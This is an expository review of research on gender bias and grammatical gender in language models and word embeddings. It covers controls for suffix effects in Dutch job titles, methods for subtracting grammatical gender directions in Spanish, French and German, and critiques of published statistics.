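One of the paper's significance tests can't be right. In pro-stereotypical sentences, accuracy was 78% for women and 93% for men. This difference of −15 points should give a negative z-value, around −7 using the paper's own method and published word lists, but the paper reports +2.03, with a p-value of 0.04. The main table doesn't mark the difference as significant, while the appendix caption describes all the differences as highly significant. The error matters little, since this comparison mixes marked and unmarked titles anyway, but it is a reason to recalculate the other tests before relying on them.

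All the sentences also follow one pattern. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reworded 40 English test patterns while keeping the meaning similar, and the gender bias result changed for 13 of them. Nine went from a significant difference to none, and one reversed direction. A Dutch test could add a pattern with *werkt als* ("works as") or put the job title in a longer sentence containing *zij* and *haar*. A mixed model like the one Shrestha and colleagues used for English could then include the variation between patterns in the reported uncertainty.

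### Correlation and cause

Klein and colleagues warn that they can't attribute the results to the ending alone: "We can claim correlation but not causation." Their gender direction mixes what the model learned about endings with what it learned from the contexts in which words appear.

Changing *directeur* to *directrice* does cause the change in score, since the rest of the sentence stays the same, but it is unclear which property of the title is responsible. *Directrice* ends in *-trice*, but it also occurs almost entirely in sentences about women, so a model that had learned nothing about endings could still place it on the female side. Invented job titles with real endings would distinguish the effect of the ending from the effect of the contexts in which the word occurs. Using separate directions for grammatical and semantic gender might also do this, though these are hard to construct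 for Dutch.

The evidence for a causal effect of the job is weaker, because nobody can change a job's stereotype while keeping its title. The gap of more than 50 points between the two groups of unmarked titles may reflect word frequency and writers' habits as well as the stereotype.

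## Checking that the suffix is the cause

In the Dutch test, adding a feminine ending moved most job titles to the female side of the gender direction. But *directrice* differs from *directeur* in more than its ending. It is rarer, the model may split it into different pieces, it can sound belittling, and it occurs almost only in texts about women. Any of these differences could produce part of the effect, so each needs its own control.

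### Rarity and word pieces

Some measures class a word as female because it is rare. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found this in older systems that give each English word one fixed position. Their score was a word's average similarity to eight female words, such as *she* and *daughter*, minus its average similarity to eight male ones. In one of these systems, GloVe, common words tended to score as male and rare words as female. The pattern survived when they randomly shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia and retrained the system, even though shuffling destroys the associations between words and leaves their frequencies intact. A likely reason is that a word's position partly reflects how common it is, and *he* occurs more than three times as often as *she* in Wikipedia.

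This artefact would push *directrice* in the same direction as its ending does. It may not arise in BERT, which Valentini and colleagues did not test, but a researcher can easily check for it by comparing feminine titles with equally rare unmarked titles. If the rare unmarked titles don't drift towards the female side, rarity isn't the cause. The researcher could also retrain a model as small as the Dutch one on shuffled text, where any remaining gap between *directeur* and *directrice* would be an artefact.

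Rare words also break into more pieces. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2023) studied translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. Native speakers translated 40 job titles, which gave 67 German and 45 Spanish pairs. The feminine forms usually had more pieces than the masculine ones, and in German, titles with more pieces had the wrong gender in translation more often. Once Eluz and colleagues took frequency into account, the number of pieces made no significant difference in any of the three languages. With so few pairs, they could have missed a small effect.

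Splitting also matters for the Dutch result because Klein and colleagues averaged the representations of a job title's pieces. The piece with the ending contributes half of the average if the model splits *kapster* into *kap* and *ster*, but only a third if it splits *metaalbewerkster* into three pieces.

BERT receives each piece of a word as an entry number in its vocabulary, without the spelling. If *directrice* has its own entry, the input contains no separate *-trice*, and whatever the model has learned about the word comes from the contexts in which it occurred. The suffix itself can therefore affect the model only in job titles that are split into pieces. Researchers should report whole and split titles separately and, among the split titles, compare masculine and feminine forms that have the same number of pieces.

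### Meaning and training contexts

Checking pairs by hand catches differences in meaning. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) used a language model to suggest common job titles in Spanish and French, removed ambiguous, obsolete and rare ones, and kept 100 pairs in each language after confirming that both forms name the same job. French *directeur* and *directrice* passed this check. The Dutch pair might pass too, even though its forms differ in prestige, because only speakers' ratings would reveal that difference.

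Training contexts are harder to rule out, because a model can learn a noun's gender from very little text. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, taught new French nouns to two small models, an LSTM and a transformer (the type of network behind BERT and chatbots). Both treated every word as a single unit, so endings could not help them. The experiment went as follows:

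1. Create a noun by averaging the positions of two existing nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as *bague* ("ring", feminine) and *bracelet* (masculine).
2. Show the model between one and ten sentences that reveal the new noun's gender, such as "I saw the …" with *le* or *la*.
3. Adjust only the positions of words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
4. Test the noun in a different construction, for example by checking whether the model now prefers *verte* or *vert* ("green") after it.

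The LSTM usually needed only one sentence.

| Gender shown by | Tested on | Correct, feminine | Correct, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| article | adjective | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| article | participle | 90.6% | 97.5% |
| adjective | *lequel* / *laquelle* ("which") | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| participle | *lequel* / *laquelle* | 95.6% | 92.5% |

The transformer learned more slowly from articles. After five sentences, it reached 88.6% for feminine nouns and 98.0% for masculine ones. In a similar task, 25 French speakers also favoured the masculine, and their feminine answers on *lequel* and *laquelle* were close to chance.

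If one sentence can establish a noun's gender, a model trained on dozens of sentences that use *directrice* for women doesn't need the ending to associate the word with women. The comparison isn't exact, because the French nouns named objects and the sentences showed grammatical gender, while a Dutch model has to learn from words such as *vrouw* and *haar* that a *directrice* is a woman.

### Invented job titles

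Invented titles remove the word's own history. Klein and colleagues suggest pairs such as *blorateur* and *bloratrice*, which they propose for future work and did not test. Neither word occurs in the training text, so the two are equally rare, name no real job and have never appeared near a woman or a man. A test could work like this:

1. Write several dozen stems that fit Dutch spelling but don't resemble a real job.
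2. Add pairs of real endings, such as *-ateur* and *-atrice* or *-er* and *-ster*, and keep the pairs that split into equally many pieces.
3. Put both forms into a sentence without another gender cue, such as *Ik ben …* ("I am a …").
4. Subtract one score from the other, average over the stems, and compare the result with the difference for real pairs.

If real pairs differed by 4 points along the gender direction and invented pairs by 3, the ending alone would be enough to produce most of the effect. If invented pairs differed by only 0.5, the model would have learned most of the difference between *directeur* and *directrice* from the contexts they appear in.

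Klein and colleagues describe invented words like *blorateur* as free of stereotypes, which is probably too optimistic. A model learns what *-ster* means from real words such as *verpleegster*, and might carry over an association with caring jobs as well as with women. Researchers could find the worst cases by using several endings and asking speakers what kind of work a *blorateur* does.

Recent models can handle invented words. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly classified 19 of 20 invented adjectives that, like *asleep*, cannot come before a noun, and DeepSeek V4-Flash correctly classified all 20. The test was in English and did not involve gender.

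A researcher could also combine invented titles with the French teaching method. One group of sentences would always use *blorateur* for a woman, and another would use *bloratrice* without any clue to the person's gender. If *blorateur* moved to the female side, context would be enough to put a title there without the feminine ending. The ending could also be enough without context, which would be the case if *bloratrice* was on the female side before any teaching.

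Neither outcome shows how a model handles a common real word. A person or a model has to rely on the ending of an invented word like *bloratrice*, but may have learned *directrice* as a whole. The results apply most directly to rare titles such as *metaalbewerkster*, which the model has to build from pieces.

### Nonsense sentences

A related method uses real words to build sentences that are meant to be grammatical but meaningless. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) starts with sentences that have a full grammatical analysis, in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. It replaces each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with another word that appeared elsewhere in the same grammatical role, then puts the new word in the right form and corrects details such as *a* and *an*.

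Native speakers judged 72.5% of the German sentences grammatical, 78.2% of the English and 86.7% of the French. For an earlier method, the figures were 9.5%, 35.9% and 0%. Arps and colleagues then trained a classifier to recover each sentence's structure from a model's representations. With a multilingual BERT, the classifier linked 80.2% of words correctly in ordinary German sentences and about 4 points fewer in nonsense sentences. With a multilingual left-to-right model, accuracy on ordinary German sentences was similar, but it fell by about 8 points on nonsense. Most of the information about structure therefore didn't depend on the sentence making sense.

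For job titles, nonsense sentences can test the gender direction itself. In real books, *moeder* ("mother") may appear with children and kitchens more often than *vader* ("father") does, and a classifier could learn those topics instead of gender. If it still separates the two words in nonsense sentences, topic isn't the explanation. Removing a stereotype about plumbers still requires invented titles, because *loodgieter* is the same familiar word even in a nonsense sentence.

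### Nouns whose gender is independent of the person

The feminine ending in *Ärztin* both puts the noun in the feminine class and means that the doctor is a woman. Epicene nouns, such as feminine *die Person* and masculine *der Mensch*, have a grammatical gender but don't specify the gender of the person. If the gender of the people a model describes differs between these two nouns, the difference must come from something other than the meaning "woman".

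Gnadt and colleagues wrote six German prompts that asked for a description of a person but mentioned no job, hobby or trait. They collected 2,004 answers from each of eight models, about 334 per prompt. A program counted the gendered words in each answer, a language model classified the person's gender, and they included an answer only if the two results agreed. The table's estimates for each noun assume that *Person* and *Mensch* each account for half the answers. The last column comes from a separate set of 457 prompts that contained a stereotype.

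| Model | Women, all answers | Gender matches noun | Women after *Person* (estimate) | Women after *Mensch* (estimate) | Gender matches stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 80% | 94% | 34% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 53% | 96% | 90% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% | 65% | 43% | 13% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 77% | 98% | 44% | 60% |
| Sauerkraut | 29% | 56% | 35% | 23% | 64% |
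| Uncensored | 38% | 79% | 67% | 9% | 58% |
| Occiglot | 29% | 66% | 45% | 13% | 60% |
| Euro | 70% | 57% | 77% | 63% | 68% |

On these estimates, every model described women more often after *Person* than after *Mensch*, by between 6 points (Claude 3 Haiku) and 60 points (GPT-4o mini). Ranking the models by the effect of the noun gives a different order from ranking them by the effect of the stereotype. Uncensored followed the noun strongly and the stereotype least, while Euro did almost the opposite. All eight are small models from before the current generation, so these effect sizes may be out of date.

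Part of the gap may come from grammatical agreement. A text that correctly refers back to *die Person* with *sie* ("she") could be mistaken for a description of a woman, even if the person's gender is unknown. Two of the researchers checked 240 answers by hand and found the automatic labels 95% accurate. Such mislabeling is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points, but it could explain a gap of 6. Asking for a first name would avoid the problem.

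A stronger test would pair both nouns with the same stereotype, for example by describing both *eine Person* and *ein Mensch* as working on a building site. It could also use nouns closer to job titles, such as *die Lehrkraft* ("teacher", feminine) and *der Lehrling* ("apprentice", masculine), and neuter nouns such as *das Mitglied* ("member").

### The same idea in image generators

Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) tested image generators with similar nouns in *Beyond Content*, so their results may not carry over to models that write text. They chose 200 nouns, 40 each in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, whose grammatical gender contradicts the gender stereotype. For example, French *une sentinelle* ("a guard") is feminine, although people associate guards with men. They put each noun into four sentence patterns, which made 800 prompts. DALL-E 3, Ideogram 3 and Flux 1.1 Pro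 produced 28,800 images from these prompts and their English and Chinese translations.

| Nouns | Share measured | Five gendered languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | men | 74% | 23% | 32% |
| feminine | women | 38% | 35% | 20% |

These figures are averages of the detailed results. The paper's abstract gives 28% instead of 35% for women in English, which would make the feminine effect look larger than the 3 points reported in the main text.

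Masculine nouns raised the share of men by 51 points over English, while feminine nouns hardly raised the share of women. Saeed and colleagues suggest that developers have worked harder to reduce stereotypes in English, though they can't prove it. The Chinese images fit this explanation, since Chinese has no grammatical gender and they still show more men than the English ones. Suppose that grammar has an equally strong effect in both directions, and that using a language other than English also shifts all images towards men. The comparison with English then implies 27 points for grammar and 24 for the general shift, and the comparison with Chinese implies about 30 and 12. On these assumptions, the effect of grammar is similar with either baseline.

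Some results go against the average. For feminine German nouns, DALL-E 3 showed women in 25% of images, against 53% for the English translations. The prompts also contained gendered words besides the noun. The French ones included *seule* or *seul* ("single") and *engagée* or *engagé* ("engaged"), so the effect is that of the whole phrase. Some translations differ in meaning, too. French *un commérage* and German *der Tratsch* mean gossip as talk, whereas an English *gossip* can be a person.

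### Comparing layers

Looking at every layer of a model can show where the effect of an ending arises. The researcher trains a separate gender classifier on each layer, then calculates the effects of the ending, the subject and the job at that layer. Klein and colleagues expect lower layers to reflect mostly the form of words and higher layers to reflect more of their meaning and context.

Split titles allow a more precise comparison. The piece *metaal* starts with the same representation in both *metaalbewerker* and *metaalbewerkster*. If the rest of the sentence is the same, any difference at *metaal* in a later layer must come from the ending. A researcher can follow that difference through the layers and see whether it points in the female direction.

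Classifiers can also find patterns that a language model did not learn in training. Arps and colleagues therefore ran theirs on models with random weights and on word representations from before the first layer. Classifiers on the trained models scored at least 15.9 points higher than all of these baselines. A study of job titles needs the same comparison.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

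A classifier can find gender in a representation even if the model doesn't use it to choose a pronoun. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives an example with singular and plural in English. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation down into a short list of active features. In the small model Pythia-70M, only some of the features that marked a noun as plural affected the verb. Removing those that did from *men* in "the men in the park" made the model produce singular verbs. Features for the singular had less influence, as if the model treated singular as the default. Feminine and unmarked titles might differ in the same way, so a test should make changes in both directions.

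Changing a representation and observing the output gives stronger evidence than only reading the representation, but the size of the change matters. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined a feature that is active when a question concerns an unfamiliar name. Pushing the feature far beyond its normal range made a model decline to answer, but setting it to values that occur with real questions had little effect. Likewise, moving the representation of *directeur* so far along the gender direction that the model writes "she" would not show that the model normally relies on that direction.

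Che and Li instead copy values between matching inputs. Suppose a model gives *haar* ("her") a probability of 90% in *De directrice belde … collega's* ("The director called … colleagues") and 20% after *De directeur*, a natural difference of 70 points. With invented results, the two tests look like this:

- **Installation** copies the value of *directrice* along the gender direction into the sentence with *directeur*. If *haar* rises from 20% to 55%, the value reproduces 35 / 70, or half, of the difference.
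- **Removal** copies the value of *directeur* into the sentence with *directrice*. If *haar* falls from 90% to 83%, removal eliminates 7 / 70, or a tenth.

Such a result would mean that the value can influence the pronoun, but the model hardly depends on it when other information points to a woman. A third test, called rescue, disturbs an early layer, restores the value in a later one and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. Che and Li measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue results, because removal can miss information that the model stores in several places.

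The experiment closest to grammatical gender is in *Understanding or Memorizing?* (Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold, 2026), which studied German articles in six models by changing the models' weights, the adjustable numbers that stay the same from one sentence to the next. The article *der* is masculine when the noun is the subject, but feminine in the dative, the case used after *mit* ("with"). The researchers calculated which weight changes would replace one article with another in one grammatical setting, and trained the method to leave all other settings alone.

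One such change replaced *die* with *der* for subjects. If it had made the models treat feminine nouns as masculine, they should also have shifted from *mit der* towards the masculine *mit dem*. In five of the six models, *der* instead became more likely after *mit*. Changes involving the same two articles also affected many of the same weights. For *der* and *die*, the most similar pair of changes shared 84% of their 1,000 most affected weights on average, compared with 39% in a control group whose changes involved different articles. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations instead of a general rule.

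The evidence is only suggestive, since most probabilities moved by less than one percentage point. Even a model with a perfect rule must output either *der* or *die*, and changes near that last step could affect every use of those words. Still, the experiment suggests that tests of job titles need a further check. If a change makes a model write *der* before *Ärztin*, the researcher should also test other grammatical cases and nouns for objects before concluding that the change altered the noun's gender.

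The table lists what each control should show if the form of the title or the stereotype of the job is responsible.

| Control | Explanation it excludes | If form is the cause | If stereotype is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare equally rare titles | Rarity | Marked titles still score as more female | Scores follow the job in both forms |
| Match the number of pieces | Splitting | The gap between the forms remains | Scores follow the job in both forms |
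| Check meaning and prestige by hand | A different job or status | The gap remains in the checked pairs | Scores follow the job in both forms |
| Invent titles with real endings | The word's own training contexts | *Bloratrice* scores as more female than *blorateur* | The two score alike |
| Use epicene nouns with each stereotype | The meaning "woman" in the ending | The person's gender follows the noun | The person's gender follows the job |
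| Copy values between sentences | Information the model contains but doesn't use | Values from *directrice* change the pronoun after *directeur* | Values from *kapper* change the pronoun after *directeur* |

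## Separating two kinds of gender inside word representations

In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) scored words along the line from "she" to "he" in models trained on Wikipedia. The feminine Italian noun *zuppa* ("soup") scored −0.079, almost as far to the female side as the English word *nurse*, which scored −0.10. The masculine *secolo* ("century") scored 0.073. Since centuries have no gender of their own, grammar is the most likely source of that score.

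Nouns for things therefore offer another way to separate grammar from stereotype, besides controlling the words in the test sentences. A researcher uses these nouns to find where a model represents grammatical gender, then subtracts it before looking at job titles.

### How agreement moves nouns

Most of this work used older systems that give each word one fixed position. Agreement affects that position because it changes the words that appear around a noun. Italian *viaggio* ("journey", masculine) appears with *lungo* ("long"), while *gita* ("trip", feminine) appears with *lunga*. In English, *journey* is among the ten words closest to *trip*, but *viaggio* isn't among the ten closest to *gita*.

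Gonen and colleagues measured the effect on 529 pairs of inanimate nouns using cosine similarity, which is 1 for word vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Language | Pairs with the same gender | Pairs with different genders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English translations of the Italian pairs | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
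| English translations of the German pairs | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

The English rows control for differences in meaning between pairs. German nouns of the same gender happened to be closer in meaning, which accounts for more than half of the German difference. Subtracting the English figures leaves an apparent grammar effect of 0.048 for Italian and 0.033 for German.

Gonen and colleagues tried a standard remedy from English, setting every Italian noun's score on the gender direction to zero, but this reduced the extra similarity between nouns of the same gender by only 17%. Changing the training text worked far better. They made the gendered words around Italian nouns feminine throughout, reduced the words around German nouns to their dictionary forms, and retrained the systems. The extra similarity fell by 92% in Italian and 100% in German, which is good evidence that agreement causes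 it. Before they corrected for the quirks of each language, such as *delle* and *dei* ("of the") having separate dictionary entries, the reductions were only 35% and 12%.

Grammatical agreement can also hide a stereotype. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained word embeddings on film subtitles in four languages and tested whether career words lay closer to male words and family words to female ones. The association was statistically significant in English and Dutch but not in German or Spanish. In those two languages, they found a much stronger association between masculine nouns and male words, and between feminine nouns and female words. The effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average associations divided by the spread of the individual words' associations, was 1.9 in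 both languages. Values above 0.8 count as large, and the maximum in this test is 2.

### Subtracting the grammatical direction

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, proposed using two directions instead of one for Spanish and French. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a general gender direction, *d*, from pairs such as *hombre* and *mujer* ("man", "woman"). Subtract one word's position from the other's in each pair, and take the main direction in which these differences run.
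2. Find a grammatical direction, *d_g*, from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. Linear discriminant analysis looks for the line along which the groups' averages lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group. It predicted the gender of unseen nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.
3. Remove from *d* whatever runs along *d_g*. If *d_g* has length 1, the result is

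*d_s* = *d* − (*d*·*d_g*) *d_g*

Zhou and colleagues call the new direction, *d_s*, the semantic gender direction. It is at right angles to *d_g*. The subtraction was needed because *d* and *d_g* overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.389 (an angle of about 67 degrees).

In an invented two-dimensional example, *d_g* is (1, 0) and *d* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *d*·*d_g* is 0.6, and *d_s* is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Positive scores are male and negative ones female.

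| Word | Position | Score along *d* | Score along *d_s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *muro* (wall) | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| *torre* (tower) | (−1.0, 0.0) | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| *abogado* (lawyer) | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| *abogada* | (−1.0, −0.5) | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| *enfermero* (nurse) | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| *enfermera* | (−1.0, −1.0) | −1.4 | −0.8 |

The words for wall and tower move to zero, as they should. The job titles keep half of their original gap, 1.2 instead of 2.4, because *abogada* and *enfermera* refer to women. That gap is the same for lawyers and nurses, but the midpoint of each pair is 0.2 for lawyers and −0.2 for nurses. If the model links law to men and nursing to women, the link shows up in this difference between midpoints.

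Zhou and colleagues measured bias in much the same way, comparing how strongly the masculine title is associated with male words and the feminine title with female words. Their basic score doesn't show which association is stronger, so it would be 0.4 for both jobs in the example, while a signed version would give 0.4 and −0.4. The signed Spanish scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the English scores for the same jobs. English has no grammatical gender, so the agreement suggests that the Spanish scores reflect something about the jobs.

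In the examples Zhou and colleagues plotted, feminine job titles lay farther to the female side than masculine titles did to the male side. The researchers treat this as bias, but the generic masculine could also produce it by drawing titles like *abogado* towards the middle. Differences between jobs are therefore better evidence of a stereotype than an imbalance that all jobs share.

The nouns they use to define grammatical gender are also less pure than the method requires, since they include "woman" alongside "water" and "table". Words for people bring the meaning "female" into *d_g*, so the subtraction removes some of the meaning it was supposed to keep.

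### Removing grammar more than once

Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages*, tried to exclude people and animals from their noun lists, and studied French, German, Italian, Polish and Spanish. They also changed what they subtracted from. Zhou and colleagues corrected the gender direction, whereas Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan corrected every word *w*:

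*w′* = *w* − (*w*·*d_g*) *d_g*

They found *d_g* by training a support vector machine on 6,000 nouns. This classifier identified a noun's gender with about 96% accuracy. After they removed *d_g*, a newly trained classifier was still right about 75% of the time, so a single direction doesn't hold all the information about gender. They kept finding and removing new directions until the classifier did no better than chance.

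The table gives effect sizes before and after. The grammar test measures whether feminine nouns for things lie closer to words like "mother" and masculine ones closer to words like "father". The other tests measure whether men are associated with science and women with the humanities, and whether boys' names are associated with careers and girls' names with family. A positive number means the association fits the stereotype or, in the grammar test, the noun's grammatical gender.

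| Language | Grammar | Science | Career |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.82 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.77 → 1.14 |
| German | 1.55 → 0.30 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| Italian | 1.79 → 0.58 | −0.01 → 0.35 | 0.75 → 0.91 |
| Polish | 1.85 → 1.34 | −0.26 → −0.07 | 0.59 → 0.91 |
| Spanish | 1.83 → 1.23 | −0.32 → 0.04 | 1.31 → 1.52 |

Removing grammatical gender raised all ten stereotype scores. Before the removal, the science scores in Spanish and Polish ran against the stereotype, partly because the humanities lists contained more masculine nouns than the science lists. After it, the career association was significant in all five languages, but the science association was significant only in German. Removing grammatical gender doesn't always reveal a stereotype. The feminine noun *fuerza* ("strength"), for example, went from a strong female association of 1.0 to almost exactly zero and showed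 no male association.

The grammar effect remained large in Polish and Spanish. This is odd, because if a classifier can only guess a noun's grammatical gender, masculine and feminine nouns should not separate along any line, including the one from "mother" to "father". Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suspect that their method removed only part of the grammar in these languages. Alternatively, the result may reflect peculiarities of the nouns in the grammar test, which used far fewer nouns than the classifier.

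Repeated removal could also delete real meaning, so the researchers tested whether the systems could still complete analogies such as "man is to woman as nephew is to niece". Accuracy stayed the same in French and Spanish and rose by one to three percentage points in the other languages. The reported figures combine these family analogies with others about capital cities, so a small loss of accuracy on the family analogies could go unnoticed.

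### Does grammatical gender colour a noun's meaning?

Subtracting grammar in this way is safe only if nouns for things carry no other information about women and men. A well-known experiment by the psychologist Lera Boroditsky and colleagues suggested that they do carry such information. German speakers, whose word for "bridge" (*Brücke*) is feminine, described bridges with words like "elegant", while Spanish speakers, whose word (*puente*) is masculine, preferred words like "sturdy". Several later studies failed to reproduce such results, as Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024) acknowledge in *What an Elegant Bridge*.

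Mihaylov and Shtedritski tested the same idea on a language model, Mistral-7B. They asked it 50 times for adjectives to describe each noun, in ten languages, and translated the adjectives into English to remove the endings that mark gender. They then trained a classifier to predict each noun's gender from the adjectives. Its accuracy ranged from 54% in Hindi to 69% in Greek, with 60% in German and 63% in Spanish. When they trained it on nine languages and tested it on the tenth, its accuracy was 59% for both German and Spanish but no better than chance for Hindi.

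The result shows that adjective choice correlates with gender, but not that gender influences the choice. All ten languages are related, and nouns with similar meanings often share a gender across them. The lists may also have included words for people, since the model used *brave* and *dedicated* mostly for masculine nouns.

An invented example shows how meaning alone can create the link. Suppose writers use "deep" for 10% of abstract nouns and 2% of tools, regardless of gender. If 80% of feminine nouns and 20% of masculine ones are abstract, and the rest are tools, "deep" will describe 8.4% of feminine nouns and 3.6% of masculine ones. Comparing nouns with the same mix of meanings removes the difference.

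Stanczak, Du and colleagues (2023), in *The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics*, made this kind of comparison for German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They built on *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns* (2020), which had reported a link between gender and adjectives without controlling for meaning. Their model predicts the adjectives that describe a noun on Wikipedia from the noun's meaning, *n*, and its gender, *g*. To estimate the effect of gender alone, they set the gender to *g* for all nouns and averaged over their meanings:

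p(adjective | do(gender = *g*)) = Σ p(adjective | *g*, *n*) p(*n*)

The "do" marks a gender that the researcher imposes on a noun, rather than the one it already has. They measured the link in bits, where 1 bit means that the adjective reveals which of two equally common genders the noun has. Controlling for meaning reduced the link from between 0.24 and 0.55 bits to below 0.001 bits in every language.

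Stanczak and colleagues call the remaining effect insignificant in their abstract, but their results show that it differs significantly from the effect in models trained on shuffled gender labels. The effect is so small that this discrepancy hardly matters. A more serious problem is that each noun has only one gender in the data. There are no descriptions of a masculine *Brücke*, so the estimate depends on how the model separates the effect of meaning from that of gender. However, Stanczak and colleagues got the same result when they represented meaning with dictionary relations instead of text, which makes it less likely that gender had influenced the measure of meaning.

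The evidence favours the view that grammatical gender has little effect on how writers describe things, but the correlation can still distort *d_g*. If feminine nouns are more often abstract, a direction learned from them will partly point towards abstractness, whatever causes the correlation. Learning *d_g* from pairs of nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders could reduce this problem. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used such pairs in their grammar test, for example Italian *molecola* ("molecule", feminine) and *atomo* ("atom", masculine), but not to define the direction.

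### Contextual models of Spanish and French

Xiao and Li extended the method to contextual models such as BERT in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*. They collected 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns for things, half masculine and half feminine, and placed each one in ten neutral template sentences and in sentences from Wikipedia. They kept their 100 pairs of job titles per language for the evaluation. They took the representations from the last layer of each of four models.

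Xiao and Li compared three ways of finding *d_g*. The centroid method draws a line from the average feminine noun to the average masculine noun. The other two methods were a support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis. After removing each direction from the word representations, they calculated how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns had disappeared (*R*) and how much of the gap between masculine and feminine job titles remained (*P*). Their trade-off score is the harmonic mean, 2*RP* / (*R* + *P*), which is high only if both numbers are high.

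| Method | Noun gap removed | Job-title gap kept | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| centroid | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

These scores can't come from the formulas as printed. The paper defines the remaining gap by removing *d_g* from each word and then measuring the word along *d_g* again. Since *d_g* has length 1, the result is always

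(*w* − (*w*·*d_g*) *d_g*)·*d_g* = *w*·*d_g* − *w*·*d_g* = 0

Every noun and job title would score zero. *R* would be 1, *P* would be 0, and the trade-off would be 0 for all three methods. The paper later refers to a separate "raw semantic gender direction", and measuring the gaps along that axis would explain the scores. Xiao and Li have published their code, so other researchers can check which axis they used.

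The noun score also favors the centroid method. This method removes the direction connecting the two groups' averages, which leaves no gap between them along any axis. The evaluation used held-out nouns, but with thousands of nouns, their averages will be close to those of the nouns used to find the direction, so a score near 1 is almost guaranteed. Discriminant analysis looks for a direction that separates individual nouns, which need not be the one connecting the averages. Its low noun score therefore doesn't show that its direction is worse for classifying nouns.

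Xiao and Li conclude that templates give better grammatical directions than natural text, but their trade-off scores for the centroid method are more mixed. The table shows the versions that weight every noun equally.

| Language and model | Templates | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, BETO | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| Spanish, mBERT | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| Spanish, XLM-R | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| French, CamemBERT | 0.875 | 0.837 |
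| French, mBERT | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| French, XLM-R | 0.855 | 0.860 |

Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six rows, and the averages are almost equal, at 0.882 for templates and 0.876 for Wikipedia. Templates removed more of the noun gap in every row, but by at most 0.016. They may also cause a problem, because putting *el* or *la* before each noun could teach the method to recognise the article. Articles plausibly influence even older systems. In *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, Veeman and Basirat (2020) deleted the articles from Swedish training text, and a gender classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 86%.

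### Why keeping the gap says little about stereotypes

A high job-title score is a good sign when the goal is to remove grammar without damaging meaning, because *profesora* means a female teacher and should remain distinct from *profesor*. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan divide semantic gender into gender identity, which separates a rooster from a hen, and social bias, which links doctors to men. The gap between *profesor* and *profesora* is largely gender identity, so a model with no stereotypes could keep all of it.

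In the two-dimensional example, lawyers and nurses had the same gap, although the model linked one job to men and the other to women. To measure that link, researchers need to compare the midpoints of many pairs and check whether they follow people's ratings of the jobs. Xiao and Li's 100 pairs have no stereotype labels, so the scores for those pairs can't show whether the remaining gender information is social bias. The midpoints also need careful interpretation, because writers may use the masculine title for women more often in some jobs than in others. This analysis therefore needs corpus counts, for the same reason the crossed test does.

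### Why the method does not carry over to Dutch

The method needs masculine and feminine nouns for things, which Dutch lacks. Spanish and German have thousands of them, while standard Dutch mainly distinguishes *de*-words from *het*-words. Veeman and Basirat predicted a noun's class from its position with 93% accuracy, compared with 75% for calling every noun a *de*-word. Dutch systems therefore contain grammatical gender, but *directeur* and *directrice* are both *de*-words, so removing the difference between *de*-words and *het*-words should leave the difference between the two titles almost unchanged. McCurdy and Serbetçi grouped Dutch with English for this reason.

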